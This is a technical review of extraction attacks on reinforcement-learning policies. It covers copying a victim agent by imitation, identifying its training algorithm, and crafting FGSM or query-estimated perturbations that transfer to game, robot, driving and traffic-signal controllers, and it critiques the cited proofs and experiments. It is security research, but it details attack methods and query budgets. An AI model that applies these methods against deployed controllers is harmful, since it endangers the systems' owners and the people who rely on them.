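Chen and colleagues call an attack a (δ, ξ)-extraction if, for every sequence of states s₁, …, s_T, the victim's actions a* and the copy's actions a satisfy

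$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{i=1}^{T} r(s_i,a_i^*) - \mathbb{E}\sum_{i=1}^{T} r(s_i,a_i)\right| \le \delta, \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[d\left(\{a_i^*\},\{a_i\}\right)\right] \le \xi$$

where r is the reward and d measures the distance between two distributions of actions. The first condition is meant to capture accuracy and the second fidelity.

They then give a theorem that reduces extraction to imitation learning. It applies to an imitation algorithm whose copies always stay within a distance ε of the victim's action distributions. Such an algorithm yields a (δ, ξ)-extraction under three conditions: the attacker searches the same class of policies as the imitation learner, the rewards at stake on the steps where copy and victim disagree add up to less than δ, and ξ is at most ε.

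The last inequality is reversed. The proof requires ε to be at most ξ, because a copy within 0.1 of the victim may not be within 0.05 of it. This error doesn't affect the experiments, where Chen and colleagues set ε and ξ equal.

The argument about reward has a more serious flaw. The proof cancels the rewards on all steps where the two policies agree, which leaves only the few steps where they differ. That works if both policies pass through the same states, but in a real episode they may pass through different states after their first disagreement.

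CartPole, the simpler of the paper's two tasks, shows the problem. The policy pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, and earns a reward of 1 at every step until the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, the cart moves too far from the centre or time runs out. The reward doesn't depend on the action, so all policies earn the same on any fixed sequence of states. Even a policy that always pushes left meets the accuracy condition with δ = 0, although the pole soon falls when that policy controls the cart.

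A sound proof has to compare which states the two policies reach as well as what they do there. Let ρ(s, a) be the share of its time, discounted by γ, that a policy spends in state s taking action a. The expected discounted return is then exactly

$$V = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,r(s,a)$$

so two policies with nearly the same ρ must earn nearly the same return. *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019) gives the bound

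$$|V^* - V| \le \frac{2\sqrt{2}\,R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{D_{\text{JS}}(\rho,\rho^*)}$$

where the star marks the victim, R_max is the largest possible reward, and D_JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of how far apart two distributions are. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 100. A divergence of 0.0001 then limits the gap to 2.8.

The guarantee is much weaker if the copy matches the victim's actions only on states that the victim visits. For this case, Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, derive a bound that contains 1/(1 − γ)², the discounted counterpart of the T² in the older bound on behaviour cloning. An average KL divergence of 0.0001 between the action probabilities now allows a gap of 283, more than the range of possible returns.

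One of the theorem's conditions concerns the class of policies, which is the set of functions that the copy's network can represent. This set depends on the network's layers and outputs, and two networks with the same layers can choose the same actions even if DQN trained one and PPO the other. The condition matters most for the attack because Chen and colleagues take it to mean that the attacker must use the victim's training algorithm. But the theorem gives no reason to identify the algorithm first, so the case for doing so rests on the experiments.

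### Guessing the algorithm from the moves

To build the classifier, Chen and colleagues trained shadow models, which are the attacker's own policies, trained with known algorithms. They used DQN, PPO, A2C and two other actor-critic methods: ACER, which reuses old experience, and ACKTR, which limits each update somewhat as TRPO does. For each algorithm, they kept 50 models that scored above a threshold on CartPole and another 50 on Pong. Each model supplied 50 action sequences, for a total of 12,500 per task.

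The classifier is a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a memory of earlier items. It receives 200 consecutive actions, without the states, and outputs a probability for each of the five algorithms. Those 200 actions cover a whole episode of CartPole but only a small part of a Pong episode, which can last 10,000 actions.

On CartPole, the classifier identified the right algorithm 82.4% of the time on average, compared with 20% for guessing. The rate was 99% for PPO but only 54% for ACER. An ordinary feed-forward network reached 60%, and two simpler methods, a support vector machine and a random forest, reached about 45%. Accuracy was higher on Pong, where the classifier identified every DQN sequence correctly. Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement to Pong's six actions, which carry more information than CartPole's two. DQN may stand out because it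 always takes its top action, while the other four algorithms choose actions at random and so occasionally make odd moves.

These figures probably overstate how well the classifier would do on a real victim. Chen and colleagues split the sequences at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing, without keeping each model's sequences together. A typical shadow model therefore had about 40 sequences in the training set and 10 in the test set, and the classifier could score well by recognising individual policies.

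A second experiment on CartPole is a better guide because it used newly trained victims with settings absent from the classifier's training data. The table gives the percentage identified correctly.

| Victim's settings | A2C | PPO | ACER | ACKTR | DQN | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 82 | 99 | 54 | 82 | 95 | 82.4 |
| Learning rate +50% | 73 | 98 | 58 | 86 | 80 | 79 |
| Learning rate −20% | 86 | 91 | 52 | 91 | 72 | 78.4 |
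| Twice the training | 71 | 83 | 71 | 87 | 88 | 80 |
| One extra layer | 72 | 65 | 59 | 66 | 96 | 71.6 |

The accuracy stays far above chance, so the classifier did learn traits shared by policies trained with the same algorithm. Adding a layer lowered accuracy the most, and the rate for PPO fell from 99% to 65%. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture should expect results closer to the last row, and perhaps worse if several settings differ at once. The models also came from a single library, OpenAI Baselines, so some of the shared traits may come from its code and default settings.

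Chen and colleagues suggest running the victim several times and choosing the algorithm identified most often. This removes errors caused by chance events in one episode. It won't help if the victim usually plays like a policy trained with another algorithm, because the same error then recurs in every episode.

They also altered 200 Pong sequences to find which actions most changed the classifier's output. For A2C these were often "up" moves near the start, for ACKTR "down" moves near the start, and for DQN early pauses. It is hard to see why A2C itself should lead to moving up and ACKTR to moving down. These patterns could easily disappear with another implementation or another version of the game.

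The classifier also requires 250 trained policies for each task. With only five candidate families, an attacker could instead train copies with all of them and keep the one whose actions best match recordings held back for testing. Chen and colleagues estimate that imitation takes about as many resources as training a policy from scratch, so ten attempts per family would take the equivalent of about 50 training runs. The classifier makes more sense for an attacker with many victims on one task, since it needs training only once. The attacker could also use the shadow models as retrained surrogates and craft perturbations against many of them together, as Pan and colleagues did with simulated robots.

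If the victim's algorithm is not among the five, the classifier's answer will be wrong. *Model Extraction Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning Based Controllers* describes an approach that doesn't require knowing the algorithm. The attacker uses the reward function to list candidate policies at which training could have stopped, then discards those that don't fit the victim's recorded actions. Listing the candidates requires sampling a grid over all the network's weights. Even with two values per weight, a network of 100 weights has 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, so the method is infeasible for a network as large as an Atari policy.

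### Training the copy against a discriminator

For the copying stage, Chen and colleagues used generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL, which Ho and Ermon introduced in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016). It trains two networks against each other. The generator is the copy itself. The discriminator D takes a state and an action and estimates the probability that the pair came from the copy and not from the victim. The objective is

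$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{D}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log D(s,a)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\log\left(1-D(s,a)\right)\right] - \lambda H(\pi)$$

where π is the copy, π* is the victim, H(π) measures how random the copy's actions are, and λ sets how much that randomness counts. Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the copy in the environment and record its states and actions.
2. Adjust the discriminator to raise the objective, which makes it better at telling the copy's pairs from the victim's.
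3. Treat log D as the cost of each step and improve the copy with a reinforcement-learning update, so that it produces more pairs that pass for the victim's.

The best possible discriminator outputs D = ρ/(ρ + ρ*), and the copy is trained to minimise log D. If the copy produces some pair three times as often as the victim does, D is 0.75 and log D is −0.29. If the victim produces it three times as often as the copy, D is 0.25 and log D is −1.39. Training therefore moves the copy towards what the victim does more often. When the two distributions match, D is 0.5 everywhere and the discriminator no longer guides the copy.

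With the best discriminator, the first two terms of the objective equal the Jensen–Shannon divergence between ρ and ρ*, apart from constants. The bound on return depends on this same divergence, so GAIL addresses the problem that the theorem does not cover. If the copy reaches states the victim never visits, the discriminator can detect them and penalise the actions that led there. GAIL needs no further queries to the victim, but it does need access to the environment. Ho and Ermon's copies required about as much interaction as the original experts had needed to learn the task.

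Chen and colleagues' formulas for this stage mix two conventions. One formula trains the discriminator to give high values to the copy's actions, and the other rewards the copy for receiving high values. As printed, they would reward the copy for being easy to detect. The copies did learn, so this is probably a notation error, but anyone repeating the work has to correct it.

### How close the copies came

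Chen and colleagues measured the quality of their copies only on CartPole, using PPO and DQN as generators and repeating the imitation 30 times. The copy had a good chance of matching the victim's return when the generator and victim came from the same family, but rarely matched it when the families differed. In one case, a PPO generator never reached the return of an ACER victim. Chance also affected the result within the same family. A PPO copy of a PPO victim fell short in the first training cycle but matched the victim's return in the second.

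The wrong algorithm family probably did not limit the copies' performance. The PPO victims in the same experiments earned the maximum score on CartPole, so PPO can produce a policy that does so. The difficulty may lie in getting a particular combination of GAIL, generator and settings to train reliably.

A much larger study found no general need to match algorithms. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, trained more than 500,000 agents on continuous-control tasks with many variants of GAIL. SAC produced the demonstrations for five simulated robots. Across the study's tasks, copies trained with SAC did about as well as those trained with TD3 or D4PG, two descendants of DDPG. PPO copies needed more interaction with the environment, as on-policy methods usually do. The study scored copies by return, so it doesn't show whether matching the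 algorithm brings a copy's actions closer to the victim's.

Other attacks do not match the copy's training algorithm to the target policy's. Wu and colleagues note that Stealthy Imitation trains its copies by behaviour cloning, which uses no reinforcement-learning algorithm, and that an earlier attack succeeded with perturbations crafted on copies trained by DQfD.

On CartPole, a high return is weak evidence that a copy has imitated anything. In Chen and colleagues' formula, the copy's reward at each step is the discriminator's output, which is never negative. The copy can earn more reward just by making the episode last longer, which is all CartPole requires. Orsini and colleagues found that rewards of this kind did much better on tasks where good play prolongs the episode, but the advantage disappeared once they corrected for the bias toward longer episodes.

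The comparison of actions is more convincing. Chen and colleagues presented the same states to the victim and its copy, drew 100 actions from each and computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets. For PPO, the divergence was below 0.05 on 97% of states, and DQN copies were also close to their victims. Policies trained from scratch with the victim's algorithm differed from the victim far more, so imitation brought the copy closer to the victim than using the same algorithm alone did.

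However, the threshold of 0.05 is loose for an attacker interested in decision boundaries. Suppose the victim pushes left with probability 0.58 and the copy does so with probability 0.42. By the paper's formula, the divergence is about 0.026, which counts as a close match, yet the two policies prefer opposite actions, so a score of 97% on this measure doesn't mean their most probable actions agree in 97% of states.

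A watermarking test shows how a copy can differ from its victim outside normal play. In *Sequential Triggers for Watermarking of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Behzadan and Hsu (2019) trained a CartPole policy to respond to four artificial states with a fixed pattern of alternating pushes. These states place the cart 5 units from the centre with the pole at 25 degrees. A real episode ends before either value is reached, at 2.4 units or 12 degrees. An owner who suspects theft can test the suspect policy on these states. The marked policy scored 500 on this test, and three unmarked policies scored less than 3.

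Chen and colleagues trained three watermarked victims with each of A2C, PPO and DQN, then copied them. The copies earned the same return as the victims in normal play but did not reproduce the watermark. The watermark is a response to artificial states that recordings of normal play don't contain, so the copies could not learn it. Behzadan and Hsu designed this watermark to detect theft of the policy's weights and treated imitation as a separate problem. Later schemes hide the mark in ordinary states or, in *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking* (2025), in behaviour that an owner can check from a distance.

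Observations with small perturbations may also fall outside the recordings, but the watermark states lie much further from normal play.

The attack may also be harder to carry out on larger tasks. In *FLARE*, Tekgul and Asokan (2023) worked with policies for Pong and MsPacman. They tried to implement Chen and colleagues' method but couldn't obtain good copies, and they suggest that the original tasks may have been simpler. This is only one failed attempt, but the original paper tests transfer on Pong without reporting returns or action comparisons for its copies there.

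### The transfer test in Pong

Chen and colleagues attacked Pong victims from all five families. The surrogates were copies from the victim's own family and, for comparison, shadow models from other families. The team used FGSM with an infinity-norm budget of 0.15 to craft 1,000 perturbations on each surrogate, then counted how many succeeded on the victim. The copies produced higher success rates, averaged over three runs of each experiment.

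The comparison changes two things at once:

| Surrogate's algorithm | Trained to imitate the victim | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Same family as the victim | Tested | Not tested |
| Different family | Not tested | Tested |

The copies may have done better because they imitated the victim, because they shared its algorithm, or both. Huang and colleagues had already found that sharing the algorithm helps when the surrogate is trained from scratch, so some advantage was to be expected even without imitation. Chen and colleagues could have checked this with little extra work, because they already had 50 same-family shadow models for every Pong victim from the first stage. Testing a copy trained with the wrong algorithm would have shown whether identifying the family helps an attacker who can already imitate the victim.

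The large perturbation budget makes the size of the advantage hard to interpret. On a scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.15 is about 38 grey levels out of 255. This is 150 times the ε at which Huang and colleagues' direct attacks often halved the return, and more than twice the budget that Kalra and colleagues used on robot policies. Random noise of this size might change many actions by itself, but Chen and colleagues report no noise baseline. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, knowing the algorithm mattered most at small ε, so a smaller budget would have been a better test of the central claim.

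The success rate also counts individual observations, so it doesn't show how many points a Pong victim would lose.

Chen and colleagues attribute the result to policies from one family having more similar gradients, but they did not measure gradients. An experiment by Tekgul and Asokan suggests that the similarity varies between families. They crafted a fixed pattern on one Pong policy and added it to the observations of another policy trained separately with the same algorithm. They picked the first policy from five candidates because it behaved most like the second in normal play. The table shows how often the two policies chose the same action under the pattern.

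| Algorithm | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 45% | 49% | 40% |
| DQN | 37% | 37% | 33% |
| PPO | 56% | 68% | 76% |

PPO policies responded more alike as the budget grew, although neither had imitated the other. DQN and A2C policies did not. At Chen and colleagues' budget of 0.15, a shared algorithm might therefore explain much of a PPO copy's success but little of a DQN copy's. The figures support this only loosely, because they varied widely between patterns and measure agreement rather than how often the pattern changed the second policy's action.

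Chen and colleagues found PPO victims the hardest to fool in their test. They attribute this to PPO's greater robustness, citing Huang and colleagues, who tested A3C, TRPO and DQN but not PPO. A direct attack on the same PPO victims would show whether they resist perturbations in general or only those crafted on other policies.

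## Attacking the victim through its copy

A copy is useful for this kind of attack only if perturbations crafted on it also change the victim's actions. Chen and colleagues tested this in Pong with a budget of 0.15. Two studies from 2019 used smaller budgets and different kinds of copy. In *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, Behzadan and Hsu attacked CartPole policies through copies built from a few thousand recorded steps. Xiao and colleagues, who revised their paper in 2022, attacked policies for games, simulated robots and a driving simulator through copies fitted to the victim's outputs. Work of this kind is still scarce, and in October 2025 Wu and colleagues described extraction attacks on deep reinforcement learning as limited.

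### The steps of the attack

The attack has five steps, and each can fail in its own way.

1. Record the victim's observations and actions. The recordings may cover too few situations, or show the observations in a different form from the one the victim received.
2. Train a copy on the recordings. The copy may choose the right actions and still have the wrong gradients.
3. During the attack, read each new observation and compute a perturbation on the copy. The perturbation may be too small to fool even the copy, or may fit peculiarities that the victim doesn't share.
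4. Replace the victim's observation with the perturbed one before the victim acts. This leaves only a fraction of a second in many tasks. Xiao and colleagues class FGSM as fast enough for real time.
5. Compare the victim's actions and return with those from an unattacked run and from a run with random noise of the same size. Without the noise run, the attacker can't tell whether the copy contributed anything.

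The third step can also backfire when the copy and the victim prefer different actions. FGSM pushes the input away from the action that the copy prefers. Suppose the only actions are left and right, and the copy prefers left but the victim prefers right. The perturbation then pushes towards right, which the victim would have chosen anyway. The attacker can't correct this by watching the victim's move, because the victim moves only after it receives the perturbed observation.

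If the attacker sends only perturbations that fool the copy, the share of steps on which the attack succeeds is

$$P(\text{victim's action changes}) = P(\text{copy fooled}) \times P(\text{victim fooled} \mid \text{copy fooled})$$

The last factor is the transfer rate in the strict sense. The overall success rate can be low because perturbations transfer poorly or because the attacker seldom found one to send.

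Counting changed actions also doesn't show how an attack causes damage, so in their traffic-signal experiment Saleh and colleagues logged the signal's behaviour too. With up to ten phantom vehicles per lane, the attacked road's share of green time rose from 46% to 66%, and the signal changed phase less often. The extra waiting therefore came from serving one road for too long, not from time lost to frequent switching.

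### Building the copy with DQfD

Behzadan and Hsu built their copies with deep Q-learning from demonstrations (DQfD). Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, designed it for legitimate use by engineers who have recordings of an existing controller and want a new agent to perform well from its first day. The agent first learns from the recordings alone, then continues to learn from its own experience.

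The attacker records the state, the action, the next state and the reward at every step. The experiments used only passive recordings, although Wu and colleagues' survey describes the attack as querying the victim repeatedly. Behaviour cloning doesn't need the reward, but this extra requirement is trivial in CartPole, where every step earns a reward of 1.

The copy is a network that estimates action values, and its training loss has four parts:

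$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{1} + \lambda_1 L_{10} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{im}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{reg}}$$

The λ factors set how much the last three parts count. The first part is the one-step loss of double DQN,

$$L_{1} = \left(r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'; \theta') - Q(s,a;\theta)\right)^2$$

where a′ is the action that the current network, with weights θ, values most in the next state, and θ′ is an older snapshot of the weights. This loss makes the values of successive states consistent with each other. The second part, L₁₀, does the same over ten steps, using ten recorded rewards before it relies on an estimate, so information about later rewards reaches earlier states faster. The fourth part, L_reg, penalises large weights, which reduces overfitting to a small set of recordings.

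The third part makes the network imitate:

$$L_{\text{im}} = \max_a\left[Q(s,a) + l(a_E,a)\right] - Q(s,a_E)$$

Here a_E is the action that the victim took, and l is 0 for that action and a fixed margin for every other. Behzadan and Hsu set the margin to 0.8. If the victim pushed left and the copy assigns a value of 10 to left and 9.5 to right, the loss is (9.5 + 0.8) − 10 = 0.3. With left still at 10, the loss is zero once the value of right falls to 9.2 or below.

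Hester and colleagues found this term essential. The recordings don't show what would have happened if the demonstrator had chosen other actions, so the data can't determine the values of those actions. Q-learning takes the maximum estimated value over all actions, so without the term it would use any estimate that happened to be too high and spread the error to other states.

The imitation term requires the same gap of 0.8 whether the victim's decision was clear or almost a tie, so the copy's margins are a poor guide to the victim's. FGSM may therefore fail to change the copy's action in a state where the same perturbation would have changed the victim's. An attacker who sends only the perturbations that fool the copy, as Behzadan and Hsu did, would miss those cases.

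After 5,000 updates on the recordings, the copy starts to play the game. It keeps the recordings in its replay memory permanently, but the imitation term applies only to recorded steps. On its own steps, the copy learns only to earn more reward. Hester and colleagues' agents eventually beat the best human demonstration in 14 of 42 Atari games. Outperforming the demonstrator is useful to an engineer, but an attacker wants a copy that keeps the victim's mistakes, and long training of this kind may remove them.

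### Transfer in CartPole

The victims came from a companion paper, *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness* (Behzadan and Hsu, 2019), which trained one CartPole policy with DQN for 100,000 steps, one with A2C for 500,000 and one with PPO2, an implementation of PPO, for a million. Each policy takes the cart's position and velocity, the pole's angle and the velocity of the pole's tip as input. An episode ends after 500 steps if the pole is still up.

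For each victim, they built three copies, from 5,000, 2,500 and 1,000 recorded steps (ten, five and two full episodes). They then ran FGSM with ε = 0.01 on the copy at each state of an episode. When the perturbation changed the copy's action, they showed the same perturbed state to the victim and counted a successful transfer if the victim's action changed too.

The table gives the number of successful transfers per 500-step episode, averaged over 100 episodes, and the share of all steps that this represents.

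| Recorded steps | DQN victim | A2C victim | PPO2 victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 175.11 (35.0%) | 156.44 (31.3%) | 173.94 (34.8%) |
| 2,500 | 78.19 (15.6%) | 151.47 (30.3%) | 112.96 (22.6%) |
| 1,000 | 3.30 (0.7%) | 21.58 (4.3%) | 74.71 (14.9%) |

Behzadan and Hsu don't report how often FGSM fooled the copy, so these percentages aren't strictly transfer rates. The 175 successes against DQN would be a transfer rate of 88% if FGSM fooled the copy on 200 steps per episode, but 44% if it did so on 400.

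With 5,000 recorded steps, the attack using DQfD copies succeeded about as often against PPO2 as against DQN. With 1,000 steps, the DQN victim had by far the fewest successful transfers and the PPO2 victim had the most. If the copy's algorithm had to match the victim's, as Chen and colleagues argue, the copies should have worked best against the DQN victim, because DQfD and DQN both learn action values.

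This doesn't refute the claim, because each column concerns a different victim, and the PPO2 policy may have had smaller margins. A direct test would be to attack the same PPO2 victim through both a DQfD copy and a copy trained with PPO. Still, the result shows that an attacker can change many of a PPO policy's decisions through a value-based copy, without knowing how the owner trained the policy.

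Behzadan and Hsu also conclude that transfer improves with more recordings. They attribute this to a smaller gap between the data that trained the victim and the data that trained the copy. The trend holds for all three victims, although doubling the recording from 2,500 to 5,000 steps hardly helped against A2C. Each cell is based on only one copy, and averaging over 100 episodes doesn't account for variation between training runs, so the size of each drop is uncertain.

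The recordings were also a small part of the copies' training data. The copies built from 5,000 recorded steps then played CartPole themselves for 100,000 steps, as long as the DQN victim's entire training, and still had not converged to an optimal policy. An attacker with that much access to CartPole could have trained a DQN surrogate from scratch, but Behzadan and Hsu didn't test one. The drop with fewer recordings suggests that imitation helped, but copies with fewer recordings may also have played worse, which alone could have made their gradients less sensible.

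Attacks transfer easily in CartPole. Any policy that balances the pole has to push towards the side on which the pole is falling, so two competent policies will probably agree on the signs of the gradients that matter most. With only four inputs, even random signs are often right. If all four inputs matter equally, random signs have the full effect of a direct attack one time in 16 and half the effect one time in four. In that case, if the victim's small margins are also spread evenly, random-sign noise of the same size would flip about 19% as many actions as a direct attack under the linear approximation. If only one input matters, it would flip half as many. In Pong, which has far more inputs, the effects of random signs almost cancel. Behzadan and Hsu report no noise baseline, so an unknown share of the successes in the table needed no copy.

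The budget is also hard to judge because the same ε applies to quantities with different units. CartPole gives the pole's angle in radians, so an ε of 0.01 is about 0.6 degrees, or 5% of the 12-degree limit at which the episode ends. For the cart's position, 0.01 is 0.4% of the limit.

Behzadan and Hsu don't report the victims' return in this test. The episodes apparently ran to their full 500 steps, which requires the pole to stay up. Either the victims kept acting on the clean states, or their actions changed only where they rated both pushes almost equally and could easily correct a wrong one. In either case, the test doesn't show that a transferred attack makes the pole fall.

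### Learning when to perturb

In another experiment, Behzadan and Hsu used the same copies to decide when to attack. They assumed that every perturbation would succeed, so the experiment involved no adversarial examples and didn't test transfer. At each step, an attacking agent either left the victim alone or forced it to take the action to which the copy assigned the lowest value.

The attacking agent is a DQN. It loses 1 point of reward for each perturbation, and when the episode ends it receives 500 minus the victim's return. An extra step of balancing therefore lowers its total reward as much as an extra perturbation does, so withholding a perturbation doesn't help it if the victim then survives at least one step longer.

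The table compares attacks through the copies with the full-access attacks from the companion paper. It gives the average number of perturbations and, in brackets, the number of steps before the episode ended, which is 500 minus the reported loss of return.

| Source of the action values | DQN victim | A2C victim | PPO2 victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victim itself | 6.95 (8.9) | 8.71 (11.8) | 7.72 (9.5) |
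| Copy from 5,000 steps | 7.12 (9.3) | 8.48 (9.1) | 8.73 (9.8) |
| Copy from 2,500 steps | 8.09 (11.9) | 8.73 (12.4) | 7.76 (12.8) |
| Copy from 1,000 steps | 10.55 (13.6) | 6.23 (12.8) | 7.31 (22.4) |

When the copy came from 5,000 recorded steps, episodes lasted only about nine steps out of a possible 500, so with seven or eight perturbations the attacker controlled most of the victim's moves before the pole fell. Episodes in the full-access tests were also short, which explains why Behzadan and Hsu found most of the perturbations there in the first few steps.

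Behzadan and Hsu conclude that attacks become less efficient with fewer recordings. For the DQN victim, the number of perturbations rose from 7.12 to 10.55. Against A2C and PPO2, however, the copies from 1,000 steps led to fewer perturbations than those from 5,000, though the victims kept the pole up longer. A poor copy barely weakens the attack here because CartPole has only two actions, and an attacker who can force either one at will needs to know very little about their values to topple the pole.

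A tighter limit on the number of perturbations would make their timing matter more. In the companion paper, Behzadan and Hsu penalised attackers with full access for using more than five perturbations. DQN then lost 462.5 points of return, PPO2 lost 268.2 and A2C lost 224, so the victims' losses differed much more. They did not repeat this test with copies.

The two experiments together do not show that seven FGSM perturbations crafted on a copy would end an episode. FGSM changed the DQN victim's action on at most 35% of steps. If each attempt succeeded independently at that rate, the chance of seven successes in a row would be below 0.1%. The real odds are probably worse, because the attacker has to force a wrong push when the pole is already leaning. The victim's margin should be large then, making a small perturbation least likely to work.

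A copy can also be unreliable for choosing when to attack. Saleh and colleagues tested a rule that attacks only when the copy's scores mark a decision as critical. On their copy of the traffic controller, almost no decision met the criterion, so the rule attacked only 4% of steps. It didn't lengthen the average wait, while a PGD attack on 77% of steps nearly tripled it. Adjusting the threshold would probably have helped, but an attacker who has only the copy can't easily tell how well its score margins match the victim's.

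### Distilling a copy from the victim's action values

Xiao and colleagues' attacker submits observations to a DQN victim and receives the value of every action, whereas Behzadan and Hsu's attacker saw only the action chosen. Xiao and colleagues' attacker then divides the values by a constant τ, turns them into probabilities with a softmax, and trains the copy on them by distillation.

If the copy fits perfectly, its scores equal the victim's values divided by τ, plus the same constant for every action. Dividing by τ doesn't change the sign of any gradient, and the constant cancels in the difference between two actions' scores. The copy therefore also learns which decisions were close, information that DQfD's fixed margin discards.

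Xiao and colleagues tested the attack on DQN policies for Pong, Enduro (an Atari racing game) and TORCS (a driving simulator), and on DDPG policies for two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper. They give the distillation loss only for DQN. They limited perturbations to 0.005 and 0.01 in the infinity norm for the Atari games and the robots, and to 0.05 and 0.1 for TORCS. They crafted the perturbations with FGSM on copies with the victim's architecture and on copies with a different one, and did the same with retrained surrogates.

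In TORCS, attacks made with either kind of copy did more damage than attacks made with either kind of retrained surrogate. Xiao and colleagues plotted the returns without printing the values, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. They also plotted results for the other environments but don't discuss this comparison for them.

In Chen and colleagues' Pong test, the copies had two possible advantages over the other surrogates, because they had imitated the victim and also shared its algorithm. The TORCS result helps separate the two. Xiao and colleagues' retrained surrogates used the same algorithm as the victim, with different seeds and architectures. A shared algorithm therefore can't explain why the copies did better in TORCS, and imitation is the likely reason. The experiment doesn't show whether matching the algorithm would help an attacker who has no copy, because Xiao and colleagues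 never varied the algorithm.

One plausible reason for the copies' advantage is that they agree with the victim about which action to take. The TORCS policy has nine actions, which combine steering left, steering right or going straight with speeding up, slowing down or doing neither. Two policies that drive equally well could often disagree on whether to speed up. When they disagree, FGSM on a retrained surrogate pushes the victim away from an action it wasn't going to take. A good copy predicts the victim's action more often, so its perturbations more often target the correct action, even if its gradient is no better. Xiao and colleagues didn't measure the effect of action agreement or gradient quality.

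These experiments tested only small differences in architecture. In TORCS, the two networks had the same three convolutional layers, and one had an extra layer near the output. In the Atari games, the networks differed in their number of filters. Saleh and colleagues' more recent copy of a PPO traffic controller differed more from its victim. It had wider layers and a different activation function, and it was trained by plain classification on two recorded episodes. Attacks using the copy's gradients did about as well as attacks using the victim's own, but in that setting almost any copy's gradients would have pointed in the right direction.

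Random noise probably doesn't explain the damage in TORCS. In a related experiment, Xiao and colleagues added the same pattern of uniform noise to every frame, and it was not effective at either budget. Unlike FGSM, uniform noise changes most pixels by less than ε, so noise that changed every pixel by exactly ε would have been a fairer comparison.

Attacks through the copies might also have done more damage with a better method than FGSM, which targets the current action without accounting for what happens next. Xiao and colleagues used full access to the TORCS victim to train a second network to produce perturbations that minimise the return. This attack outperformed FGSM and caused many crashes, but they didn't try it through a copy.

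### Estimating the gradient with queries

An attacker who can see the victim's action values can also do without a copy and estimate the gradient directly. For each input i, the finite-difference method uses

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i} \approx \frac{L(s+\delta e_i) - L(s-\delta e_i)}{2\delta}$$

where L is the attacker's loss, computed from the victim's answers, e_i is a vector with 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere, and δ is a small step. The estimate concerns the victim itself, so it avoids the problem of mismatched gradients. For a smooth function, the error shrinks with the square of δ. If the victim returned only its chosen action, the two answers would nearly always be the same, and the estimate would be zero.

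The drawback is the number of queries. An 84 × 84 image with one value per pixel needs 84 × 84 × 2 = 14,112 queries. An average unattacked TORCS episode lasts 1,351 steps, so attacking every step would take about 19 million queries. Behzadan and Hsu's largest recording has 5,000 steps, about a third of the number of queries this method needs for one image.

To reduce the cost, Xiao and colleagues used the fact that important pixels tend to lie close together. Their adaptive method

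1. picks some pixels at random and estimates the gradient there;
2. keeps those where the gradient exceeds a threshold θ;
3. estimates the gradient at the neighbours of the pixels it kept;
4. repeats the last two steps for a set number of rounds.

They prove that this finds more of the important pixels than random sampling if an important pixel's neighbours are more likely to be important than randomly chosen pixels. In TORCS, it needed about 1,230 queries per image with 10 rounds and about 6,000 with 100 rounds, and did about as much damage as the full method.

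A bound on the estimation error helps explain why so few queries can be enough. If the method finds all S pixels whose gradient is at least θ, the total error over all d pixels is at most

$$S\,C\,\delta^2 + (d-S)\,\theta$$

with C a constant that depends on how sharply the function bends. The second term covers the pixels that the method skipped. If the estimated signs are right and the attacker leaves the skipped pixels unchanged, the attack loses at most (d − S)θ out of the ‖g‖₁ that determines its first-order effect. That is a small loss when a few regions of the image hold most of the gradient. The bound assumes that the method found every important pixel, which it can't guarantee, because it may miss an isolated region if none of its random starting points falls there.

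In TORCS, the full finite-difference attack also outperformed the retrained surrogates. But Xiao and colleagues consider both versions of the finite-difference attack too slow for real time, since the attacker would have to query the victim a thousand or more times before each move. An attacker with a copy makes all the queries in advance. If fitting the copy took 100,000 queries, that would be about as many as the full method needs for seven images, and the attack itself would need no further queries.

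Xiao and colleagues also tried a compromise between the two, in which the attacker estimates gradients on some early frames, averages them into one fixed pattern and adds it to every later frame. To save queries, the attacker uses only the 20% of early frames on which the victim's action values vary most between actions. In TORCS, patterns from the first 60 frames worked reasonably well. They required gradient estimates on 12 frames, or roughly 15,000 to 71,000 queries in total with the adaptive method. Ten early frames were enough in Pong, but 160 worked better than 10 or 60 in Enduro.

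In TORCS, frames with widely varying action values produced better patterns than frames with similar values. To justify using the varied frames, Xiao and colleagues prove that perturbing one reduces the victim's return more. But the proof covers an attack on the selected frame itself, whereas the method uses that frame to build a pattern for later ones, so the evidence for choosing them comes from the experiments.

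## Attacks built from recordings, and the comparison with random noise

Most of the attackers described so far could train in the environment or query the victim. Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019), in *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information*, studied an attacker who has only recordings of 500 episodes, with no training environment, no way to query the victim and no knowledge of how its owner trained it. Perturbations crafted on copies of the victim built from these recordings changed its actions more often than random noise of equal size, but lowered its return barely more than the noise did. If that holds generally, some of the evidence for transfer may show only that the victims were sensitive to noise.

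### Predicting the victim's next actions

The copy is a sequence model, a kind of network that researchers had developed for tasks such as translation. It takes three inputs: the victim's recent observations, its recent actions and the current frame. Recurrent layers condense the two histories, and other layers condense the current frame. The network then adds the results together and outputs the next m actions:

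$$(\hat a_t, \dots, \hat a_{t+m-1}) = f(A_{t-1},\, S_{t-1},\, s_t)$$

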